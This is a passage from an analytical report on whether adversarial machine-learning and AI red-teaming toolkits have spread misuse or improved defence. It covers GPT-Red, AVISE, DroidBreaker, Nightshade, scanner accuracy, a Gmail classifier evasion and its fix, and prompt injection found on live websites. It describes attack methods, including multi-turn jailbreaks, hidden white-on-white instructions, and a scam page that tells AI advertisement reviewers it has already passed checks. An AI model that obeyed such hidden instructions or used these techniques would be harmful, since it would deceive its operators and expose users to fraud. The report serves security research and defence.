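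The developers' views on ease of use are more relevant to toolkits. One participant said that code counts as a proof of concept only if it is automated and anyone can run it with the same results. He also called it irresponsible to give weapons to people who cannot handle them. Another wanted every step automated so he could hand the program to a testing team or to the software's maker. For these developers, ease of use is a mark of good work, because a program that runs reliably for a stranger proves that the flaw is real. They try to limit misuse by controlling when they publish and who gets the code.

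Their precautions vary. One developer publishes only after the maker of the flawed software has released a patch and users have had months to install it, and another holds back his most powerful exploits for a year or two. A third gives his full code to a national reporting body but not to the public. A fourth rarely shares working code even with the maker, because he has heard of such code appearing online days after somebody submitted it. Another participant posted his script on the web after getting no useful response from Microsoft, and saw a patch three days later. Al Alsadi and colleagues conclude that the maker's response is the main influence on what developers disclose. Their interviews show that developers give this as a reason, but a sample of 16 is too small to rank it above other reasons.

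Most of these precautions depend on a patch, so delaying publication achieves less when the attack is on a machine learning model. People who publish such attacks have a cruder choice between releasing the tool, releasing it with conditions and keeping it private.

### Three release decisions in 2026

Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026), in *AVISE*, chose to release their open-source framework from the University of Oulu, which automates security tests of AI systems. The first test tries to get a language model to give harmful instructions over several turns of conversation, and all nine models they tried did so at least some of the time. Roughly half of the attempts succeeded when a second language model adapted the attack to the conversation, compared with fewer than a tenth when the wording was fixed. Automation therefore made the attack stronger as well as saving the tester time.

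Lempinen and colleagues accept that malicious people can use the framework to look for weaknesses in deployed systems. They argue that if researchers stopped publishing such tools, security would stagnate and only malicious actors would have sophisticated ones. This is a familiar argument, and they give no evidence for the prediction. As a safeguard, they ask users to tell a system's maker about a weakness well before publishing it. Well-meaning users may do so, but the request does not stop others from misusing the framework.

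The harm from misuse is easier to imagine with DroidBreaker, which Scano, Soi and colleagues also released (*DroidBreaker*, 2026). It alters malicious Android apps so that machine learning detectors no longer recognise them, while the apps keep working. The researchers tried it on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 commercial scanners. On average, 27% of the scanners flagged the original apps and 13% flagged the altered ones. For comparison, the researchers also made a trivial change that left the apps' code alone, and 22% of the scanners flagged those versions.

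DroidBreaker's makers released its code to support reproducibility, fair comparison between attacks and better countermeasures. Their own experiments support the first reason. When they ran the public code of an earlier, well-known attack, it built only 4 of 100 altered apps against one detector and none against another, and none of the four worked properly. They could discover this only because the earlier researchers had published their code. But their own release also replaces an unreliable public tool with a reliable one. In their tests, 46 of 50 apps that DroidBreaker had altered still behaved as before.

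Scano and colleagues try to reduce the risk of misuse by documenting the tool's purpose, adding disclaimers and usage guidelines, and choosing a licence that prohibits unethical or harmful use. Such a licence may influence companies and universities, which have reputations and assets to lose, but it is unlikely to stop someone who is already breaking more serious laws by distributing malware.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published on July 15, describes a language model that the company trained to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. Training rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and a group of defending models for resisting them and finishing their tasks, so each side had to improve as the other did. Against GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of test scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%. OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red separate from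 the models it deploys so that adversaries cannot access the malicious abilities it trained into GPT-Red. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, puts this more strongly, reporting that the company considers the model too dangerous for anyone else to use.

OpenAI withheld GPT-Red but used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, the company's newest model at the time. GPT-5.6 then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, though this figure overstates the model's robustness because it had trained against the same attacker. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

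OpenAI could do this because it owns the models that need fixing. The Oulu researchers don't own the language models they tested, and the DroidBreaker team doesn't own the commercial scanners, so publishing is their most obvious way to reach the people who could fix them. OpenAI has promised to keep developing the open-source version of Promptfoo, so it doesn't seem to object to releasing attack tools in general. It seems to care more about how strong the attacker is.

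All three groups say they want to improve defence, and there is no reason to doubt them. But one released its tool openly, one released it with conditions and one did not release it at all, so good intentions are a poor predictor of how freely a tool will circulate.

### Attackers who are not wrongdoers

All three groups also assume that whoever attacks the model is malicious. Albert, Penney and colleagues object to this assumption in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). Security specialists call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker, but that person may be a protester avoiding police cameras or an academic checking a system for bias. A face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber.

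The essay gives examples of legitimate uses for several kinds of attack. Photographers at a protest can alter their pictures so that software does not detect the faces. Someone who suspects that a company trained a face recognition model on their photograph can use membership inference to find out, which may help them decide whether they have a court case. When a lender keeps its model secret, extracting information from the model may be one of the few ways to learn whether it discriminates by race or gender. A defence that makes the model more robust can block all these people along with the criminals. This is the basis for the later criticism of the 62 NeurIPS statements that treated robustness as good in itself. The two works are not independent, because Kendra Albert and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar co-wrote both.

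If this objection is right, using a toolkit for defence can also be misuse. The essay imagines a state that uses face recognition against a peaceful protest. The protesters wear clothing designed to confuse the cameras, and the state uses the defences in Baidu's toolkit to counter it. The essay therefore proposes that toolkits log how people use them and shut down when they detect abuse, and that companies refuse to harden systems where human rights are at risk. It acknowledges that voluntary measures have done little to stop governments from abusing spyware. Logging attacks on a surveillance system would also create a record of the dissidents the proposal is meant to protect.

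The objection shows that some attacks are justified, but not how many, and any tool that hides protesters will also hide robbers.

### Protecting faces and art

The most popular examples come from the University of Chicago. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) introduced a free program that makes tiny changes to people's photographs before they post them. A face recognition model that trains on the altered photographs learns the wrong features and later fails to recognise the person. This is technically a poisoning attack, and Ben Zhao, one of the tool's creators, told ID Tech Wire that the altered photo works like a Trojan Horse to "corrupt unauthorized models". But when Shan and colleagues write about misuse, they mean the face recognition systems.

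Fawkes led to tools for artists. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, an artist named Van Deun found Fawkes while looking for a way to protect photographs of herself, and wrote to ask its makers whether it could also protect her art. The laboratory later built Glaze, which alters an image of an artwork so that it looks very different to a model than it does to people. Chicago Innovation's *UChicago SAND Lab* describes Glaze's purpose as disrupting "style mimicry attacks", a phrase that casts the person training the model as the attacker.

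Nightshade, from the same laboratory, goes further and aims to damage the output of models that train on the altered images. According to Tech Newsday's *University of Chicago “Nightshade” poisons AI to protect artists*, the strategy is to make training on unlicensed images expensive enough that developers may prefer to pay artists for a licence.

People had downloaded Fawkes more than 840,000 times by May 2022. Tech Newsday reports 2.2 million downloads of Glaze since April 2023, and DailyAI's *Nightshade registers 250,000+ downloads within days of release* (2024) reports that Nightshade passed 250,000 within five days of its release on January 18, 2024. The figures cover different periods, and one person may account for several downloads. They also leave out the thousands of artists who use Glaze through its website. Even so, they suggest that easy-to-use software can bring attacks on models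 to many people without specialist training, if those people have a strong reason to want it.

It is less certain whether the tools protect their users. Emily Wenger, who helped to create Fawkes, told The Chicago Maroon that media coverage had inflated people's expectations of it. The newspaper also quotes Florian Tramèr, then a doctoral student at Stanford, as writing that software of this kind gives users a "false sense of security". The University of Chicago's *Glaze and Nightshade* lists an update that helps Glaze resist a new attack, which puts the makers of a poisoning tool in the role of defenders.

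### What this does to a count of misuse

Nightshade is hard to classify because misuse requires both a lack of authority and intended or likely harm. Artists need nobody's permission to alter their own pictures, but they intend to damage models without the owners' consent. Whether this is misuse depends on whose permission matters, and so partly on whether the developer had any right to train on the picture. Counting every download as an attempted poisoning would add a quarter of a million cases in five days, while counting the tool as self-defence would add none. Better data collection cannot resolve this difference, because the disagreement is about who is in the wrong.

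Unauthorised audits raise a similar difficulty. An auditor who extracts information from a lender's model without permission does so to expose discrimination, not to damage the system. The lender may well lose customers or a lawsuit as a result, and a researcher has to decide whether that counts as harm.

Lists of AI incidents can mix defence with misuse too. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, includes *OpenAI Develops Powerful Offensive AI 'GPT-Red' for Security Testing* (2026) in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to the entry, OpenAI uses the model internally to improve security and has not released it. Anyone who measured misuse by counting such entries would include a defensive tool that its maker withheld to prevent misuse. To produce a usable count, a researcher would have to list protective uses, audits and authorised tests separately from attacks they consider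 wrongful, and explain how they drew the line, so that readers who disagree can recalculate the total.

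## Whether easy toolkits have widened research and defence

The benefits of attack toolkits are as hard to measure as their misuse. A toolkit can make people safer only if someone obtains it, runs it on a model they are responsible for, gets a result they can trust and fixes the weakness. Download figures cover only the first step.

### How many people have the toolkits

GitHub, a website where developers publish code, lets visitors mark a project with a star, roughly as they would bookmark a page. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) gives star counts for ten free tools on November 9, 2026, including these six:

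| Tool | Main use | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Checking the quality and security of AI applications | 26,998 |
| garak | Scanning language models for weaknesses | 9,967 |
| A.I.G (Tencent) | Attacking AI agents and scanning the software around them | 7,447 |
| Giskard | Testing AI applications | 5,947 |
| PyRIT | Scripted attacks by security teams | 4,777 |
| DeepTeam | Attacking language models and agents | 3,093 |

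Many developers have heard of these tools. Promptfoo has nearly three times as many stars as garak, but developers also use it to check whether an application's answers are good, so some of the people who starred it may never have run an attack. Star counts from a single day also can't show whether interest is rising. Unlike most of the older toolkits, these projects are active, since seven of the ten had received new code in the previous three weeks.

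Downloads are better evidence of use than stars, but, as with Counterfit, they don't show whose models users test. The counts can also include automatic downloads. Some companies' systems fetch a fresh copy of a tool every time their own software changes, so one busy team can produce thousands of downloads.

### Whether the toolkits made research grow

Research on attacks grew while the toolkits were spreading. But the references that Vassilev and colleagues counted start in 2021, after CleverHans, Foolbox and ART had come out, so the total can't show whether growth sped up when these toolkits appeared. To find out, a researcher would need yearly counts from before and after each release to compare growth rates. Suppose a field publishes 100, 200 and 400 papers in the three years before a toolkit comes out, and 800 and 1,600 in the two years after. Yearly output has quadrupled since the release,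 but it has grown at the same rate as before.

Even if growth did speed up, the toolkit might be a result of it. Toolkits package published attacks, so a good deal of research has to exist first. A larger field also has more people who want a toolkit and more volunteers to maintain one. Other events can drive both research and toolkits. The spread of chatbots gave researchers a new subject and companies a reason to build garak and PyRIT, so papers and tools would have multiplied together even if neither had influenced the other.

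Citations have a similar weakness, because authors cite tools they only mention as well as tools they use. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) cites Baidu's Advbox in a passage about toolkits that none of the interviewees had heard of. Anyone measuring research use by citations would count that paper as a use of Advbox.

The evidence that shared code improves research is stronger than the evidence that it brings more people into the field. In one documented case, DroidBreaker identified a faulty attack, but this benefited specialists. The idea that easy toolkits bring newcomers into research is an inference from the fact that they require less knowledge.

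### Whether defenders lacked tools or reasons

Interviews and surveys suggest that for years many people who build models for a living did not know about easy toolkits. This is evidence that the toolkits had not spread defence beyond specialists.

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports Microsoft's interviews with developers and security staff at 28 organisations, most of them in the United States or Europe and 22 of them in fields such as finance, health care and government. All 28 said the security of AI was important to their business, but only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning and only six were ready to assign staff to it. The paper's introduction gives the number of organisations without the right tools as 25, while its detailed results give 22 of 25, leaving out three government bodies that did not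 answer satisfactorily.

But free tools already existed, and Kumar and colleagues mention CleverHans and ART as ways to test a model. So the organisations either hadn't heard of the tools, couldn't use them or had no strong reason to try. One security analyst's comment suggests the last explanation, since the analyst worried mainly about targeted phishing emails and malware and found attacks on models "futuristic".

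*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) found a similar gap between concern and knowledge in an online survey of practitioners. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025), almost two thirds of respondents rated security important or very important, but 24% had heard of none of the common attacks the survey mentioned. Later papers disagree on the sample size, which is 83 in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and 72 in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026).

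The interviews by Mink and colleagues come closest to explaining the gap. The researchers recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through a freelancing website and did not mention security in the advertisement, to avoid over-representing people interested in it. Nearly half of the interviewees did not know about adversarial machine learning, only one had ever implemented a defence, and none knew of any toolkit for attack or defence.

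The interviewees described several obstacles, and a better toolkit would remove only some of them. They found research papers hard to understand and harder to turn into working code. Several said they would look for protection in the programming libraries and cloud services they already used. Good packaging would help with that, but not in companies where nobody is responsible for a model's security or where deadlines leave no time for it. Some defences also make a model less accurate. One analyst said a bank cared so much about accuracy that its security staff, rather than the people building the model, would have to adapt.

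One interviewee's team did treat attacks on models as part of the job. The interviewee worked on military data and said of such attacks, "we see it all the time". *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of 139 practitioners, similarly found that the number of defences an organisation had depended on whether it had faced threats or expected to become a target. Cause and effect may partly run the other way, because an organisation that defends its models may be better at noticing attacks.

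Kakkad and colleagues carried out the most recent and smallest of these studies, a survey of 12 professionals. Seven said they kept up with threats to machine learning, mostly through social media and other online sources. None mentioned capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden code. The researchers also report that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models. But according to their published questionnaire, this result is based on a question about whether machine learning is essential in today's computing, which does not measure concern about attacks.

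The same team built two capture-the-flag challenges and gave them to 15 students, 10 of whom specialised in information security. In the first, players typed in sentences to train a small model until it was confident of its answers, and 12 of the 15 succeeded. In the second, a real poisoning attack, players had to feed a bakery's chatbot bad data until it misclassified a cookie, and nobody managed it within the 15 minutes allowed. An easy-to-use web page was evidently not enough for these students to carry out the attack in that time. However, the challenge gave them no ready-made attack to run, so the result is weak evidence of how they would have done with a toolkit.

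For the period these studies cover, a lack of incentives looks like the bigger obstacle, because free tools had been available for years to people who saw no reason to look for them. This is a judgement from interviews, and none of the researchers tested it directly by giving practitioners an easy toolkit and watching whether they started testing their models. Mink and colleagues published before Microsoft released PyRIT, so their interviewees could not have known the tools that are now popular.

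Incentives have probably grown since then. Agent Security Index lists several recent purchases of companies that sell attack testing for AI. The security company Zscaler announced one in November 2025, and its competitor CrowdStrike agreed to another a year later. Both probably expected customers to pay for tests of their own systems. The purchases are indirect evidence, but unlike star counts, they concern defence.

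The free tools may also still be too hard for many people. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) points to the effort of mastering several kinds of attack, and proposes that operators describe their aim in plain language to an AI agent that does the rest. If difficulty was holding defenders back, agents like this should bring in many more of them, and more attackers too, for the same reason.

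### What the scanners find and what they miss

Defenders who run a scanner need to know whether its results are accurate. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, compared garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval, a set of tests from Meta that focuses on models that write code. The Fujitsu researchers ran about 5,000 hostile prompts against four language models, then read more than 1,000 of the replies themselves to check whether each scanner had classified them correctly.

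The scanners often had not. In the worst case, garak misjudged 37% of the replies. On jailbreaks against GPT-4o, the best-known of the four models, the scanners reported very different results:

| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | Reported success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55.0% | 16.8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1% |

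A company that tested GPT-4o with the scanner garak would have concluded that jailbreaks usually work, while one that used another scanner, Giskard, would have concluded that they rarely do. Both could be roughly right, because the scanners use different prompts and garak's were more effective. But a user without much expertise sees one percentage and can't tell how much it depends on the choice of scanner.

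Some of the errors came from crude rules. One scanner treated any reply containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, so it passed a reply in which the model offered to produce unethical content. Scanners that used a language model as the judge were more reliable but still made mistakes. In one case, the judge classified a reply as harmful but passed it because it also contained a refusal. In another, a scanner applied a made-up requirement that the target model could not meet, then failed it for a proper refusal.

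*Agentic Security* (2026) describes a less visible fault. Sometimes a scanner cannot judge an attempt at all, for example because the connection failed or the model complied only halfway. Many scanners record such an attempt as a failed attack, and the paper's own tests confirmed this for PyRIT. The effect on the results follows a simple formula:

Λ′ = Λ × (1 − u₁) / (1 − u₀)

The likelihood ratio Λ is how many times more often the scanner reports a success when an attack worked than when it failed. Λ′ is the same ratio after accounting for the fault. The scanner cannot judge a share u₁ of the successful attacks and a share u₀ of the failed ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that among the attacks it can judge, a scanner correctly reports 80% of the successful ones and wrongly reports 10% of the failed ones as successes, so that Λ is 8. If it cannot judge 30% of the successful attacks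 and 10% of the failed ones, Λ′ falls to about 6.2. More seriously for a defender, the scanner now reports only 56% of the successful attacks, which makes the model look safer than it is.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, avoided both problems when they compared Promptfoo, PyRIT, DeepTeam and Dreadnode in November 2026. They ignored the tools' own verdicts and checked what had happened inside the application under attack, such as whether it had emailed out customer data. They also excluded ten invalid or incomplete attempts instead of counting them as failures. The targets were AI agents in ten open-source applications, including an email assistant and a trading program. Each tool made three attempts at each of 46 violations of security rules, for a total of 138 runs per tool.

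PyRIT, Dreadnode and Promptfoo each succeeded in 35 runs (25.4%), and DeepTeam in 29 (21.0%). PyRIT matched Promptfoo despite having less than a fifth as many GitHub stars, so popularity is a poor guide to how many weaknesses a tool finds. The tools were also fast, averaging 68 to 133 seconds per run.

Using several tools added little. The best single tools each caused 15 of the 46 violations at least once, and all four together caused 18. Every tool caused the same 12 of these. The other 28 violations never happened, which could mean that the agents were secure against them or that all four tools missed the same weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues warn against assuming that the agents were secure. Most of the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and the tools had only one try per run at planting a hidden instruction. The success rates may therefore not apply to newer models or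 to testers who make more attempts per run.

Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem for defenders, who want to find every weakness, than for attackers, who need only one method that works. Each tool found at least 12 such methods, but a clean report from one of these scanners is weak evidence that no weaknesses exist. The scanners do reliably provide a quick way to find some of the easier problems.

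### An attack that led to a fix at Gmail

Finding a weakness protects people only if someone acts on it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) followed one case from attack to repair. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify an attachment's file type and choose which of several specialised malware scanners should check it. Google had published the same version of Magika that Gmail used, so the researchers, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, could study the exact model they wanted to attack.

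Researchers found that changing 13 bytes of a file was enough to make Magika mistake its type in 90% of cases, without breaking the file. A malicious file would then go to a scanner designed for another file type. With Gmail's permission, the researchers sent a malicious PDF to their own account, and it arrived. To do this, they also had to get past Gmail's other checks, and they chose a file that popular antivirus programs did not recognise.

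Training Magika on altered files, the obvious defence, reduced its accuracy at its normal job from 99% to 97% when the training covered changes of up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% at 15. The team instead scrambled each file's bytes with a secret key, using one round of a standard encryption method, before the model read them. An attacker who practises on the public model then learns little about how Gmail's private version will react. Against this defence, an attacker who had trained 512 practice models succeeded only 20% of the time after changing 50 bytes. Google put the defence into Gmail, where it adds less than a microsecond per file. Attacks are still possible, and an attacker who can send many test files to the private model would do better than one who relies on practice models.

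This is good evidence that attack research can lead to a repair, but easy toolkits contributed little to this one. Nasr and colleagues adapted a published attack on language models that scanners such as garak already include, but they had to rework it to change bytes inside a file without breaking the file. The team included Nicholas Carlini, after whom the Carlini-Wagner attack is named, and could work directly with the engineers who run Gmail. They kept their attack code private, except for universities that ask for it, so that criminals could not use it to spread malware.

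A small firm that finds a weakness with a free scanner, by contrast, often rents its model from another company and cannot retrain it, though it can limit what the model is allowed to do. Many firms plausibly do this after a worrying scan, but that is an inference. The documented benefits of attack tools have gone mostly to people who were already experts, such as Microsoft's own testers.

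## Recorded attacks on deployed models

If easy toolkits turn people into attackers, some attacks on companies' deployed models should come from toolkit users. Investigators have found many attempts to fool such models. Most seem to involve tricks that need no toolkit, and in many other cases nobody knows what method the attacker used.

### A search for computed attacks

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* whether criminals use the attacks that researchers study. The title refers to the gradient calculation used in the fast gradient sign method and many stronger attacks. Several team members worked for companies that run or protect large systems, including Meta and Norton.

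Apruzzese and colleagues started with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In the slides for their talk, they say they found no evidence of any real incident caused by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Searching this way is a weak test on its own, because somebody who reports that a filter failed may not know why and may not use either term.

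The team therefore studied logs that a security company provided from its commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a well-known company's website to steal passwords. The detector combines several image classifiers, including one that identifies logos and another that finds password fields. Together they produce a confidence score, and the system sends pages with inconclusive scores to human analysts.

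In July 2022 the detector examined hundreds of thousands of pages imitating the 40 most targeted sites and was uncertain about 9,174. Two of the researchers went through the screenshots, asking of each page whether it could be an adversarial example. They stopped when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages. The pages they discarded simply looked unlike anything in the training data, often because a company had changed its logo or background. They then examined the 100 candidates in detail and found these tactics:

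| Tactic | Pages (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Altering the company name in the logo | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Repeating forms or images | 10 |
| Adding background patterns | 8 |
| Disguising the login wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one tactic. None of these tactics requires computing a gradient, and phishers have blurred, cropped and stretched images for decades to stop software from reading the text in them.

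Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot be certain how the phishers made the pages, because only the attacker knows whether a distorted logo came from a calculation or a guess. Near the end of their slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

The sample also has limits. Even if the 100 pages were a random sample and none contained a computed attack, these attacks could still make up about 3% of such pages, since a sample of 100 would miss them all about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A more serious problem is detection bias, which arises because some attacks are easier to notice than others. The researchers looked only at pages that had made the detector uncertain. A computed attack that worked well would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so no analyst would see it. The study is therefore better evidence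 about attacks that partly worked than about those that worked completely.

The tricks may also have achieved little. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, includes the case in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, the pages got past the model that compares their appearance with that of legitimate sites, but other parts of the system still identified them as phishing.

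People may also notice what a classifier misses. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, asked 470 people to tell phishing pages from legitimate ones. Half saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw pages designed to evade detectors. The researchers made some of the evasive pages themselves and took others, made by criminals, from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected. Participants spotted the criminals' evasive pages more easily than the ordinary phishing pages. They all knew the study was about phishing, so they probably did better than they would have at home, but both groups had the same warning.

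A trick that fools the software can thus make a page less convincing to its intended victim. However, three of the four kinds of altered page that the researchers made themselves deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing pages did. People spotted the fourth kind more easily because of its added typing errors. Criminals could therefore gain something from more careful methods, although one of the three more successful alterations, adding a background image, hardly requires a toolkit either.

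### Why simple tricks often win

In the model of the attacker's choice, a toolkit adds no attackers if the alternative already takes almost no effort, as blurring a logo does. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that the hard part is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious mark for defenders to recognise, rather than calculating an adversarial example. Research toolkits mainly supply the calculation, so they save a criminal the easier part of the work.

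A 2021 contest shows how far expertise can replace calculation. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to change each page's code so that it looked the same but got past seven detectors. They could submit as many pages as they liked, and each detector returned a probability that the page was phishing. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The organisers ranked these teams by the number of queries they had sent to the detectors: 320, 343, 608 and 9,982.

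The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to attack copies they would build of the detectors, a standard research method that takes many queries. They dropped the plan when they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred queries. Instead, they relied on their knowledge of web pages. The third-placed contestant, who worked alone, also relied on expertise.

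The contest does not show that working by hand always takes less work. The winners submitted their last entry on day 42 and the third-placed contestant on day 12, although the winners spent part of that time waiting to see what others did. The fourth team sent 31 times as many queries as the winners, but apparently automated them and may have done the least work. Automation might have won if the rules had counted hours instead of queries.

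Outside a contest, queries are harder to get. The phishers in the July 2022 study could not see the detector's scores. To learn whether a page had passed, they would have had to subscribe to the company's product, visit their own page and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says that intruders trying to evade software that watches a network for break-ins have no access to the model's gradients, and that its owners don't let outsiders query it. It also says there is no concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients for this purpose, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for that point, so this is not a second finding.

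Other defences also protect the model. Facebook's protection against spam has four layers. The first three look, in turn, for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity such as acting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, and it contains most of the image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack. The first layer is likely to detect a spammer who sends thousands of test images to find a classifier's weak spot, and blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer caught them.

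The toolkits also reflect what researchers publish, which differs from what criminals want. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% tested their methods on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion.

However, attackers who do not compute gradients may still use toolkits. Foolbox and ART include attacks that need only a model's outputs. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked Gmail's file classifier, note that a real adversary might make random changes and keep whichever work best. A criminal could run such an attack from a library or write a short program for it, and investigators could not tell which from the resulting file.

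### What the incident databases count

The search of the AI Incident Database is now four years old, and the database has more than tripled since then. As of March 2026, it contained 5,499 reports of 1,366 separate incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The database covers every sort of alleged harm or near-harm from AI, so its growth doesn't measure attacks on models.

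A more recent classification of some of the database's cases agrees with the original search, with exceptions. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) classes at least five cases as traditional attacks and two as adversarial attacks by someone with full knowledge of the model. These labels describe the kind of attack, not whether the attacker was a criminal or used a public toolkit.

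ATLAS is narrower, because it concentrates on attacks. EC-Council, which trains security professionals, says it has 57 "real-world case studies". But as in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, an entry need not be a case of misuse. Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, a copy of an early version of the list, has 11 entries, including the two students' replication of GPT-2 and MITRE's own physical attack on face identification. MITRE (2026) has since added a filter that helps users tell emerging threats from mature ones, and now updates the catalogue every month.

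The early list also includes a "camera hijack" attack on a facial recognition system, in which the fraudster replaces the live camera picture with prepared footage. The model may classify the footage correctly, so the attack resembles forgery more than an exploit of the model, and tools that compute small changes to pixels are of little help with it. One old case can't show how common face-recognition fraud has become since 2024 or what software fraudsters now use. A count of such fraud would also be weak evidence about toolkits unless investigators separated hijacked cameras and fake videos from computed attacks.

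### Prompt injection on live websites

Prompt injection doesn't require direct access to the model. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that an AI system later reads, without needing a copy of the model, its scores or an account with the company that runs it.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*, which describes what the group believes is the first reported attempt to get a scam past an AI advertisement checker using hidden text. The page, which the group reported in December 2025, sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It also contained hidden text, addressed to any AI reviewer, stating that the advertisement had already passed its checks. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a deployed advertisement checker.

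Earlier real-world cases were mostly minor. Job applicants hid "hire me" prompts in their CVs, for example, and academics hid requests for favourable reviews in their papers. The attackers behind the newer pages that Unit 42 found had more serious aims, including deleting data and making unauthorised payments. But the group could seldom see whether an attack had succeeded, so it graded severity by what the attacker wanted. Its findings are therefore good evidence that attackers have become more ambitious, but not that they have caused losses.

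A broader Google study, published in April 2026, scanned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to a summary by daily.dev, most of the injections it found were harmless pranks, attempts to influence search results or simple experiments. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate they would triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0), though one three-month rise is not enough to establish a trend.

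In 2025 security researchers published prompts that make AI systems leak data, and anyone could have reused them. SecurityWeek reports that Google found no significant number of these advanced attacks in an archive of public web pages and concluded that "attackers have yet not productionized this research at scale". This is Google's most relevant finding for toolkits because it is close to a direct test of whether published attacks spread to criminals, and in this case they mostly had not. However, the study would have missed attacks on social media or in private emails and documents. Many of the apparent injections were also articles explaining prompt injection, so an automated count could easily exaggerate misuse.

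Some injections seem to have a common origin. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports that researchers at X-Labs verified ten injections on live websites, with aims that included financial fraud and stealing the keys that give programs access to online services. Several sites used the same templates. The attackers may have shared a tool, but it's also possible that one person ran several sites or that a few people copied each other.

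Other attacks need no adversarial machine learning tool. Anyone with a word processor can hide a prompt in a document by typing it in white on a white background. In August 2026, Antipov (2026), in *Первый прецедент промпт-инъекции в иске*, reported that a court in Connecticut had barred a plaintiff from filing documents electronically because of a hidden prompt meant for AI. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, observes that people used white-on-white text, which had turned up in a US court filing, to manipulate search engines 25 years ago.

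Criminals can nevertheless buy tools for such attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) describes advertisements on criminal forums for software that generates emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month. Proofpoint, which sells email security, calls the techniques experimental and has not seen criminals use them regularly or on a large scale. It suspects criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

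If that is right, lack of motive is holding these attacks back more than lack of skill. The advertisements also suggest that the paid tools offer criminals something the free scanners don't. They produce the email or invitation that carries a prompt to somebody else's model, whereas a scanner such as garak sends prompts to a model that the tester can already reach. Producing that email or invitation resembles the engineering that Berlin described as the expensive part. But the advertisements don't show that anyone has bought these tools, and nobody outside the forums knows how many customers the sellers have.

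The main cases differ in how much investigators know about the attackers' methods:

| Case | Known result | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive phishing pages, July 2022 | Got past one model, but other parts of the system caught them | Apparently altered by hand |
| Camera hijack on face recognition | Included in an early ATLAS case list | Replaced the camera picture; software unknown |
| Scam page aimed at an AI advertisement checker, December 2025 | No confirmed success | Unknown |
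| Ten injections found by X-Labs, April 2026 | Success unknown | Shared templates; tool unknown |
| Hidden prompt in a Connecticut lawsuit, August 2026 | Court restricted the plaintiff's filing | Unknown, but possible with a word processor |
| Injection generators on criminal forums, July 2026 | Little use seen | Paid criminal tools |

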